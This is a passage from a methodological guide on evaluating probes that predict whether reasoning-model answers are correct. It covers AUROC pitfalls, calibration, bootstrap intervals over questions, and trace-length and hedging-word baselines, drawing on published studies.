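The share of attempts that succeed is a natural measure of a question's difficulty. To avoid using an attempt's own label, Bulut computes this share among the other attempts at the question, which is called the leave-one-out pass rate. Unlike a question-only baseline, this rate can vary between attempts at the same question.

For a question with k attempts, s of them correct, leaving out a correct attempt gives a score of (s − 1)/(k − 1), and leaving out a wrong one gives s/(k − 1). Every wrong attempt therefore scores higher than every correct one. On question A above, the correct attempts score 2/3 and the wrong one scores 1. This arithmetic makes the within-question AUROC 0 regardless of the model.

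In the two-question example, this lowers the pooled AUROC of the pass rate to 10/16 × 0.90, or about 0.56, even though the pass rate separates the questions exactly as well as length does. With hundreds of questions, λ is so small that the pooled figure hardly changes. A within-question figure should still be compared with 0.5, as Bulut does, because random scores average 0.5 and would also beat 0.

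*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that the problem is general. Removing a label always shifts the average of the remaining labels away from it. On random data, a predictor that returned this average got the worst possible AUROC, and one that returned its negative got a perfect 1. Ordinary logistic regression, evaluated with leave-one-out cross-validation, had an average AUROC of 0.23 on random data, where a fair test would give 0.5.

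This affects anyone who trains a separate probe for each question and tests it on one left-out attempt at a time. Giving a regression both the leave-one-out pass rate and the question's overall pass rate is also risky, because the label can be computed from their difference. The simplest fix is to estimate difficulty from attempts that are not otherwise used in the test. Every tested attempt at a question then has the same difficulty score, so the score's within-question AUROC returns to 0.5.

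### Calibration error and the Brier score

A probe's output can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the attempts it scores at 80% are correct. A good AUROC does not guarantee this. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. For attempts grouped by predicted probability, it is the average gap between each group's mean prediction and the share of its attempts that are correct, weighted by group size.

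A forecast can have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and a forecast that is always 70%. A forecast that gives 60% to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its calibration error for the same model is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43.

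This also happens with real models. When Devic and colleagues asked a reasoning model to express its confidence in words on medical questions, the calibration error was very low, mainly because nearly all the confidence ratings were close to the model's overall accuracy. Asking for a number instead raised the calibration error but improved the AUROC.

A forecast can also distinguish easy questions from hard ones, be perfectly calibrated and still not help choose between attempts at the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5%, with a confidence score of 0.95 for every easy question and 0.05 for every hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but all attempts at the same question get the same score.

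Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of getting a confidence score, averaging results over nine models and four datasets. Asking the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 gave the best calibration error (0.005 after a standard one-parameter adjustment) but the worst within-question score (52.2%). Using the probability the model assigned to "1" gave a calibration error of 0.030 and the best within-question score (62.3%). When they used each method to weight votes among ten answers, the 0-or-1 ratings did as well as an ordinary majority vote among 11.1 answers, while the probabilities did as well as one among 18.6.

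Low calibration error doesn't rule out a confound with length either. The smaller-model probe in Subhnil and colleagues' study had a calibration error of only 0.014, but its AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 once they controlled for length, difficulty and similar variables.

Calibration is also fairly easy to fix. Isotonic regression uses separate data to fit a rising curve from scores to observed success rates. Devic and colleagues point out that this removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC largely unchanged. The same procedure works on a token count, so a calibrated probe should be compared with a calibrated length baseline.

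The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. At 70% accuracy, the constant 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, and the forecast of 60% for correct answers and 50% for wrong ones has 0.187, so the more informative forecast scores better here. But the Brier score mixes calibration with separation, and it depends on how often the model is right. It also doesn't separate differences between attempts from differences between questions. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Taubenfeld and colleagues' imaginary score would have a Brier score of 0.0475, against 0.25 for a constant forecast.

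### Precision, recall and refused answers

When a probe flags attempts as probably wrong, precision is the share of flagged attempts that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong attempts that it flags. Some papers report the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If a probe flags 80% of wrong attempts and 20% of correct ones, 80% of its flags are right when half of all attempts are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, about 17% of its flags are right, although the probe is no worse at separating the two groups. A random score has an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the share of the class being detected. On a dataset where the model is right 94% of the time, that area is about 0.94 for detecting correct answers and 0.06 for detecting wrong ones. A reported area therefore means little unless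 the paper gives the base rate and says which class it treats as positive.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area is not generally better than AUROC when one class is rare, although many researchers prefer it then. They also show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. If the positives are wrong answers, those subgroups are the hard questions, so using the precision-recall area could worsen the confusion between difficulty and errors. Precision at a fixed recall is still useful to someone who has to review every flagged answer, provided the test data have about the same error rate as real use.

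Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system refuses the least promising ones. It should be reported with coverage, the share of answers kept. In the two-question example, keeping the shorter half of the traces raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. That would benefit a user, but the system achieves it by refusing every attempt at question B, including the correct one.

Gains in selective accuracy are hard to compare across datasets because the largest possible gain depends on how often the model is already right. If 70% of answers are kept, a score that ranks answers perfectly would add only six points for a model that is right 94% of the time, but about 26 points for one that is right 60% of the time. A fair test sets the share of answers kept (the coverage) beforehand and compares the score's accuracy with that of trace length at the same coverage.

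When a system samples several attempts and returns one answer, its final accuracy depends on both the score given to each attempt and the voting rule. This obvious metric can therefore hide a good score. Zhou and colleagues describe five responses to one question, four of which give the same wrong answer. If the correct response gets a weight of 2 and the others get 1 each, the wrong answer still wins the vote by four to two. The score ranked the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer would also have won if the ranking had been random.

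### Confidence intervals that resample questions

Attempts at the same question resemble each other, so 1,600 attempts at 100 questions contain less information than 1,600 attempts at 1,600 questions. If all 16 attempts at each question had the same outcome and the same score, they would provide no more information than one attempt. A confidence interval that treated them as independent would be about four times too narrow.

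The standard remedy is a bootstrap over questions:

1. From the Q test questions, draw Q at random with replacement, and keep all the attempts at each question drawn.
2. Recompute the metric on this new set.
3. Repeat, for example 2,000 times as Bulut does.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

To compare a probe with a baseline, one should score both on the same draws and take the difference on each draw, as Kirin does, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero. In the within-question version, if a question appears twice in a draw, a script that treats the copies as different questions will wrongly count pairs between them as different-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by tracking each question's original identity.

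These intervals can be wide. One of Bulut's pooled AUROCs was 0.849, with an interval from 0.735 to 0.919. It used 1,024 attempts, but these came from only 128 problems, most of which the model solved nearly every time. Kirin's within-question result of 74% came from 73 held-out pairs and had an interval from 64% to 83%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

If this bootstrap resamples the test questions but keeps the probe fixed, its interval leaves out the variation from training on different questions or assigning the folds differently. Repeating the whole procedure with several splits gives a rough idea of how much variation that adds.

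### Fixing a minimum margin in advance

A probe may add useful information even when the interval for its improvement includes zero. In Bulut's main test, adding early signals from the trace to a question-only baseline raised the AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut notes that this result is consistent with a moderate effect, and that the plan had set no margin for calling the two predictors equivalent.

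Researchers set this threshold by deciding, before seeing any results, what gain would be worth having. If they choose 0.03 and the whole interval for the probe's gain lies above it, the probe adds a worthwhile amount. If the whole interval lies below 0.03, any gain is too small to matter, even if it isn't zero. An interval from 0.01 to 0.06 shows that there is some gain but not that it is worthwhile, and one from −0.05 to 0.17 is consistent with anything from a loss to a worthwhile gain. Kirin reports results as "unresolved" when the interval is too wide to show an effect or rule one out, which is more informative than calling them negative.

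The right margin depends on how the result will be used. It should be small if reading hidden states takes almost no extra work in the system at hand, and larger if it requires more computation or access to a closed model's internals. For a scientific claim about hidden knowledge, even a small gain might be interesting, but detecting it requires many more test questions.

The same plan has to specify the weighting. Bulut's within-question AUROC from the first four tokens of a trace was 0.496 with failure weights (upper limit 0.527) and 0.515 with pair weights (upper limit 0.562). If the plan had treated anything below 0.55 as too weak to matter, only the failure-weighted result would have ruled out a worthwhile average signal.

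### Matching the claim to the metric

| Claim | Metric | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The probe finds likely errors across a mixed set of questions | Pooled AUROC | Trace length and a question-only baseline |
| The probe tells which questions the model will find hard | Between-question AUROC | A question-only baseline |
| The probe tells a correct attempt from a wrong one at the same question | Within-question AUROC, with the weighting stated | 0.5, and the within-question AUROC of trace length |
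| Hidden states add information to a baseline | Increment in AUROC, with an interval from resampled questions | The preset minimum margin |
| Hidden states add nothing worthwhile | Upper end of the same interval | The preset minimum margin |
| Users can read the probe's output as a probability | Calibration error, reported with AUROC | A calibrated length baseline |
| The probe's probabilities are good forecasts overall | Brier score | A constant forecast at the model's accuracy, and a question-only baseline |
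| Most flagged attempts are wrong | Precision at a fixed recall | The share of all attempts that are wrong |
| Refusing low-scoring answers makes the rest more reliable | Accuracy at a fixed coverage | Refusing the longest traces at the same coverage |
| The probe helps choose among several attempts | Accuracy of the chosen answer | A random choice, the shortest trace and a majority vote |

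## Trace length as a baseline

The simplest baseline for a correctness probe counts the tokens in each attempt and ranks shorter attempts as more likely to be correct. It needs no hidden states and, in its simplest form, no training data. But a poorly built length baseline makes a probe look better than it is.

### Building the baseline

Researchers first have to decide which text to count. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, counted only the tokens between the markers that enclose the reasoning. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, scored the whole output, including the final answer. The choice often makes little difference because the answer is usually much shorter than the trace, but some models keep writing after they have answered, as Kirin's did. A sensible rule is to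 count the same text that the probe's hidden states cover.

Trace length can also be measured in characters, words or steps. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) counts characters because it compares ten models that split text into tokens differently. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts words, and also treats every non-empty line as one segment. Within a single model, ranking attempts by tokens, words or characters should give almost the same order. Step counts are less reliable because they depend on layout. The same working has more steps if the model puts each equation on its own line.

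Trace lengths from different models shouldn't be ranked together. Most studies, including Devic and colleagues', compute a separate AUROC for each model. When *U-Space* pooled three models, the lengths on one dataset formed a second peak simply because the models had different typical trace lengths. Lengths from different settings for how much a model reasons shouldn't be ranked together either.

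Taking the logarithm of trace length doesn't change the AUROC of a length-only baseline, because AUROC depends only on order. It does matter in a logistic regression. With raw counts, an extra 1,000 tokens changes the predicted log-odds by the same amount whether the trace grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens or from 30,000 to 31,000. With logarithms, each doubling of length has the same effect, which seems more plausible for traces that range from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands. Logarithms also keep a few very long traces from dominating the fit.

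A baseline that assumes shorter traces are always more accurate can be wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 93.3% in the third- and fourth-shortest groups, then fell to 44.4% in the longest. A smaller model trained on R1's traces peaked at 91.1% and fell to 24.4% in the longest group. A Qwen3 reasoning model's accuracy was nearly flat across the groups.

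Ranking attempts from shortest to longest understates how well length predicts correctness when the shortest attempts are not the most accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long attempts, and gets 60, 90 and 30 of them right. If the baseline uses only these three groups, ranking the shortest first gives an AUROC of 0.64. Ranking the medium group first, then the short one, then the long one gives 0.78. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would beat the first baseline but not the second.

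A regression can learn such a curve if it gets both the logarithm of length, x, and its square:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x + c·x²))).

When c is negative, the predicted probability peaks at x = −b/(2c) and falls on both sides. The researcher should fit a, b and c on the probe's training questions, then score the held-out ones. The plain shortest-first ranking is also worth reporting, since it can't overfit.

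Some ways of adjusting length use the correctness labels. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) standardises each attempt's length using the mean and spread of the correct attempts at the same question. This is reasonable for describing the data, but it would be a bad baseline because computing it requires knowing which attempts are correct.

A trace's full length is known only when the model finishes reasoning, so it is a suitable baseline for a probe that reads the last token before the answer. Zhang and colleagues' probe scored intermediate answers, so the matching baseline is the number of tokens up to each of those answers. If a researcher cuts every trace at the same token position, the traces all have the same length and token count can't rank them.

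A live system can still use length without knowing it in advance. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, stopped the rest once three had finished reasoning, and took a vote among those three. This did better than an ordinary majority vote that used the same number of reasoning tokens.

### How well length predicts correctness

Wrong answers come with longer traces in many kinds of model. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *BARREL*, found this for several reasoning models on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and compared token counts for some of the reasoning models. These models typically used more tokens on the questions they got wrong, across model sizes and providers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found the same difference on three datasets, even in versions of an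 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason briefly.

Devic and colleagues measured how well length ranks individual attempts, which a difference in average length doesn't show. They used ten datasets, mostly of knowledge questions. For the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 to 0.810 across datasets. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence. Averaged over datasets and prompts, length and stated confidence had AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other for every model.

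The two signals partly complement each other. When Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, the sum beat each one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt for the 32-billion-parameter models. Length worked about equally well whether or not the prompt mentioned confidence.

Length predicted correctness much less well in the models these reasoning models were built from. For a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, the average AUROC was 0.558. Devic and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason changes the relationship between length and correctness.

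*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes this. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models that reasoned before answering and 0.878 for models that didn't. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. These results contradicted a prediction written down before the analysis. The paper attributes the disagreement to answer format, because length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-answer mathematics questions and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice range would include most of Devic and colleagues' results. But all the open-answer questions were competition mathematics, so the subject could explain the difference just as well.

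Either way, length can be a strong predictor without reasoning training. Across the eight models in that study, the MATH-500 figures ran from 0.838 to 0.929, which is within the range Bulut gives for published probes. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but a probe paper that reports 0.85 on competition mathematics without a length baseline gives little evidence that its probe predicts correctness better than length does.

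Length is a competitive baseline even for short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false answers) in two models that do not write long traces. A language-model judge graded the answers, which should limit the grading bias that Santilli and colleagues describe.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
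| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over three question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore is the more relevant comparison for probes because it uses the model's internal activations to measure how consistent the answers are. It did slightly better than average length for one model and slightly worse for the other. Its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89, so much of what it detects may be length.

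### Difficulty, token limits and training

The most obvious explanation for why wrong answers tend to have longer traces is that hard questions produce both. Warner and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because of an experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have a setting for reasoning effort. Raising the effort lengthened the reasoning and improved overall results, but the models still used more tokens on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. If long reasoning itself caused the errors, more effort should have made the results worse.

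Devic and colleagues tested whether question difficulty fully explains the link between trace length and correctness. They ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty and computed the AUROC of length separately at each level. Length predicted correctness better than chance within difficulty levels, including the hardest. Correct traces also grew steadily longer as difficulty rose, so difficulty does affect length.

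This rules out only the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, because two questions with the same GPT-4o rating may differ greatly in difficulty for the model answering them. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might track length more closely.

Token limits can also create a link between length and wrong answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using six mathematics benchmarks and a limit of about 32,000 tokens for most models. Responses close to the limit were almost always wrong. But complete responses well below it were also more likely to be wrong the longer they were, a trend that was especially clear above 10,000 tokens. Cut-offs therefore explain only part of the link.

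Reinforcement learning could produce the pattern by accident. In GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. GRPO divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length in tokens, so a penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer but 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones.

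A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO drops the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both methods on mathematics problems, then measured the AUROC of length on their ten datasets. The average rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. If the division were responsible for the increase, Dr. GRPO should have prevented it.

Both increases are small, which makes the experiment less decisive. TriviaQA alone accounts for about two fifths of each increase, and on another dataset the AUROC of length fell with both methods. The experiment shows that length can become more informative without this particular bias, but it doesn't rule out that the bias plays a part in models that have had far more training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger length effect in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models that had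 only learned to imitate reasoning traces. Imitation may also pass on the bias, since the traces often come from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Shorter and longer attempts at the same question

Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 attempts per question from four reasoning models and excluded those that hit the token limit. They measured how often the shortest attempt, a random attempt and the longest attempt at each question were correct. The results are averages over three mathematics contests of 30 questions each.

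| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Question difficulty can't explain these gaps, because every column covers the same questions. For all but the first model, choosing the shortest attempt gained only two to five points over a random choice, while choosing the longest lost 12 to 19. So length seems more useful for identifying attempts that have gone wrong than for finding the best one. On GPQA-Diamond, choosing the shortest attempt was at most four points better than choosing at random, and for R1-670B it was slightly worse.

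Mallappa gives a baseline that a probe should have to beat. Ranking each question's 16 attempts from shortest to longest gave a within-question AUROC of 0.715 on MATH-500 and 0.636 on GSM8K, again excluding unfinished traces. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and only 31 MATH-500 questions had both correct and wrong answers. The 8,192-token limit also cut off 17.7% of the MATH-500 attempts, so the longest ones are missing. The 0.715 figure may not hold in other settings, but both figures are well above chance (0.5).

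Two further studies support the effect with other methods. Feng and colleagues took 16 traces per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average length and success rate, and correlated the remaining differences in length and correctness. Shorter traces were more often correct for most models on mathematics and science questions. The effect was most consistent on harder mathematics questions, but a few models did better with longer traces on easier ones. *Re²* (2026) used 128 responses per problem and found a negative correlation between length and accuracy within individual problems.

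The likely reason is that some attempts take a wrong approach and continue with it for thousands of tokens. In *Re²*, the long responses typically followed an early critical mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach. Feng and colleagues had a language model map each trace as a graph and mark the steps in abandoned branches. The share of these steps predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Removing failed branches from incorrect traces also substantially improved accuracy, which suggests that a failed branch continues to influence the model after the model abandons it.

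Yang and colleagues describe two patterns behind long traces that end in wrong answers to factual questions. In one, the model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion and then abruptly guesses. In the other, it finds the correct answer but keeps analysing the question and ends up with a different one. The extra reasoning causes the error only in the second pattern.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. Among pairs of traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness, the association fell to about zero, and in one model family the longer traces were slightly more accurate. Extra words therefore do little harm in themselves, and length predicts errors because it reflects which plan the trace followed.

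### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Length becomes less useful when a model gets very few answers right. Devic and colleagues found that the AUROC of length tended to fall on subsets of hard questions where accuracy was low. Hassid and colleagues split the GPQA-Diamond questions into thirds by success rate. In the hardest third, wrong attempts were slightly shorter than correct ones for three models and equally long for the fourth. In the middle third, wrong attempts were longer for all four. On the mathematics contests, wrong attempts were longer even in the hardest third.

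Guessing may be part of the reason, since GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* works out how far lucky guesses limit any confidence signal. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)·c. A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it wins only half of those pairs. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

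K/a + ½·(1 − K)·c/a.

One model in that study answered 38.6% of four-option questions correctly. By this formula, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal from its output could have an AUROC above 0.735. A length AUROC of 0.60 is therefore closer to the maximum on these questions than it would be on open-answer questions.

Wrong attempts are sometimes shorter than correct ones because the model answers too soon. *To Think or Not to Think* found that accuracy on partly solvable questions was highest at or slightly below the average length of correct attempts, and lower for much shorter and much longer attempts. Devic and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had a length AUROC of 0.434 on one factual dataset, which means its wrong answers tended to be shorter. Reinforcement learning moved the AUROC closer to 0.5.

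Trace length is also a weak predictor of instruction following. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) correlated trace length with whether a model satisfied constraints on its output. The correlation was about −0.10 for constraints the study classes as planning and +0.18 for those it classes as precision, so a shortest-first baseline would do worse than chance on the second group. Reversing the baseline after seeing the test results would be cheating, but fitting a curve to training questions can establish the right direction beforehand.

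Even a strong length effect may not carry over to new data. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that, in all eight models, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500. In six of the models, length lost more than any other signal compared. A probe that generalises better than length would be interesting for that reason alone, provided the study tests both on the same new questions.

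### A legitimate signal or a confound

Devic and colleagues argue that trace length is a legitimate measure of confidence. It takes no extra computation, requires no change to the prompt and adds information to the model's stated confidence. It also rises with the number of forking tokens, where the model's next-token distribution tends to be spread out. On this view, a longer trace is one sign of a model's uncertainty, so a probe that picks up length is picking up real information about that uncertainty.

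The opposing case is that length reflects many things, including the question, the failed branches and the model's usual style. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* recommends always reporting a length-only baseline, because a new signal that can't outperform length may not measure anything beyond it.

Trace length is a legitimate signal for deciding which answers to check, but it is a confound when someone claims that a probe reveals hidden knowledge.

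Treating trace length as a confound can make an accurate probe look uninformative. Suppose uncertainty causes both long traces and errors, and a probe measures that uncertainty accurately. If length tracks uncertainty closely, the probe will add almost nothing to the length baseline. This would mean that a token count supplies the same information with less computation. It would be a mistake to conclude that the hidden states contain no information about the model's uncertainty.

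## Hedging and backtracking words as a baseline

If long traces are often wrong because the model kept changing its approach, counting the changes might predict errors better than counting tokens. Researchers usually estimate the number of changes by counting words that tend to accompany them, such as "wait" or "alternatively". The total is the trace's backtracking count. They count hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in the same way, and many word lists include both kinds.

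### Building the count

Hassid and colleagues searched traces for ten cues: "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure", "going back", "backtrack", "trace back", "hmm" and "hmmm". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list that adds "hold on", "maybe" and "okay". There is no standard list, so a paper should print the one it uses.

The search should ignore capitalization and match whole words. A plain text search for "but" also finds "distribution" and "contribute", and one for "hmm" counts every "hmmm" again. Devic and colleagues tested six markers ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or"). Their printed search patterns check only where a word ends, so the pattern for "or" would also match "for" and "factor", which makes the count partly a measure of length. The average AUROC with this list was within 0.02 of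 the average with trace length for all four reasoning models.

Researchers can use the raw count of hedging and backtracking words or divide it by trace length to get a rate. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example.

| Trace | Answer | Tokens | "Wait" count | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| B | wrong | 8,000 | 24 | 3 |

If we treat fewer cues as a sign of correctness, ranking by count puts A first and ranking by rate puts B first. On this pair alone, the count has an AUROC of 1 and the rate 0. The count does well here because it grows with trace length.

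It is safer to let a regression choose. If it gets the logarithms of both the count and the length, with weights b and c, then

b·log(count) + c·log(length) = b·log(rate) + (b + c)·log(length).

This is the plain count when c = 0, the plain rate when c = −b, and a mixture of rate and length for other weights. Adding 1 to every count first avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Logarithms also help because cue words come in bursts. Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. Ten cues in one paragraph are therefore weaker evidence than ten cues spread over a trace. Counting the paragraphs that contain at least one cue also reduces the effect of bursts.

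### Choosing words by entropy

A hand-made list depends on someone's guess about which words matter. Devic and colleagues instead chose words by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p·ln(p).

The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. The researchers sampled traces and computed the entropy at each position, using only the 30 most likely tokens to save time. For each token, they averaged the entropy over all the positions where the model had written it. They dropped tokens found in fewer than 20 responses and kept the 50 with the highest averages for each dataset as the forking tokens.

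The entropy is measured just before the model picks the token, so a forking token is one that the model tends to write when several continuations are plausible. For the reasoning model Skywork-OR1-32B, the 50 highest-entropy tokens across all datasets include "Perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", but also "Also", "outline" and "People". Building the list requires token probabilities but no correctness labels, and counting the tokens afterward requires only the text.

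### How much word counts add to length

Devic and colleagues compared forking tokens with trace length on their ten datasets. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Predictor | OpenThinker2-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 | 0.693 |
| Count of the 50 forking tokens | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Length and count together | 0.739 | 0.702 |
| Best single forking token | 0.724 | 0.702 |

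The count of hedging and backtracking words largely measures trace length, since the median correlation between the two was well above 0.8 in both models. Adding the count to length raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

The scores in the last row are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of the 50 tokens separately for each dataset, using the same data they scored it on. The best token was usually "maybe" for OpenThinker2 and "perhaps" for Skywork. Still, counting one word does about as well as counting every token.

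A gain of about 0.01 is expected when combining two such similar features, even if each has some information the other lacks. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.73 and bell-shaped distributions, with a correlation of 0.8 among correct attempts and among wrong ones. Their sum would then have an AUROC of about 0.74.

Devic and colleagues added length and the forking-token count without fitting any weights, as they did with length and stated confidence, so a longer trace or more forking tokens always counted against an answer. This sum can't represent the rate of forking tokens, which rises with their count and falls with length. A fitted regression can give the two features opposite signs, so it might predict correctness better from the same counts.

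Hassid and colleagues' results suggest that it would for some models. This table gives averages for finished traces on three mathematics contests.

| Model | Cues, correct | Cues, wrong | Tokens per cue, correct | Tokens per cue, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| R1-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| R1-670B | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

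Wrong traces had more cues in every model, and in the first three they also had more cues per thousand tokens. As in the invented example, R1-670B's wrong traces had more cues in total but fewer per thousand tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, wrong traces had more cues in all four models, both in total and per thousand tokens.

The researchers then sorted the traces into bins by length, most 5,000 tokens wide, and compared traces within each bin. On the mathematics contests, R1-32B's correct traces had fewer cues than its wrong ones in all seven bins. Between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, for example, correct traces averaged 88 cues and wrong ones 166. LN-Super-49B showed the same pattern in every bin that had both correct and wrong traces, and QwQ-32B showed it in all but the longest bin. For R1-670B, however, correct traces had more cues in six of the seven bins. A regression trained on R1-32B's traces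 could therefore give the cue count a coefficient with the wrong sign for R1-670B.

This comparison controls for length but not for the question, and harder questions may produce both more cue words and more errors. The length bins are also wide, so wrong traces can still be longer than correct ones within the same bin. In some models, cue words probably add some predictive information beyond length, but we can't tell from these averages how much they would raise AUROC.

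Ding and colleagues found that wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained twice as many cue words as correct ones. They interpret this as a link between errors and cue-word density, but the count would also double if the wrong responses were twice as long and had the same density.

### One word with several meanings

Cue words don't predict the same thing in every model. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of particular words as the next token after each paragraph break, averaged over the breaks so that a trace doesn't get a higher value just for being longer. In R1-32B, "wait" averaged 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in correct ones. In QwQ-32B, the largest gap was for "alternatively", which averaged 17.8% in wrong traces and 7.8% in correct ones. Even the probability of "the" differed between correct and wrong traces, but it was higher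 in correct traces for R1-32B and in wrong traces for QwQ-32B.

Three sizes of model trained on R1's traces had similar lists of informative words, so the lists seem to depend more on training than on size. A word-based baseline should therefore be fitted separately for each model.

A word can also have different roles within one trace. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at many points, had the model answer from each partial trace, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability often jumped. A "wait" before the jump usually came where the model was reconsidering or extending its approach, while one after the jump usually introduced a check of an answer it had already found.

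A backtracking count doesn't separate "waits" that come before the jump from those used for checking after it. A trace with 20 "waits" before the jump gets the same count as one with 3 before and 17 after. The method that finds the jump can't serve as a baseline, because it requires the correct answer. Tracking the probability of the model's own final answer would avoid this problem, but it would take many extra runs per trace.

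Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B with s1.1-32B, which learned to reason from about 1,000 examples. s1.1-32B produced about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but each was about a quarter as likely to precede a large rise in the correct answer's probability. Both models produced a similar number of "waits" after the jump.

These words do not necessarily cause the errors. When Hwang and colleagues stopped R1-32B from using the words associated with wrong answers, its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Ding and colleagues suppressed their cue words in a much smaller model and found little change in accuracy on MATH-500. A baseline can still use these words because it only has to predict errors, but neither result supports treating a "wait" as a mistake.

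### Comparing hedging with checking

One way to make a word count more specific is to ask whether the model checked its work after expressing doubt. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, approximate this with a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = hedging words / (checking words + 1).

A higher ratio predicts a wrong answer. The starting lists include "maybe", "probably" and "seemingly" for hedging, and "check", "verifying" and "recheck" for checking. The method then adds phrases of up to three words from 90 unlabelled traces per model, sorting them by how close their meaning is to each list.

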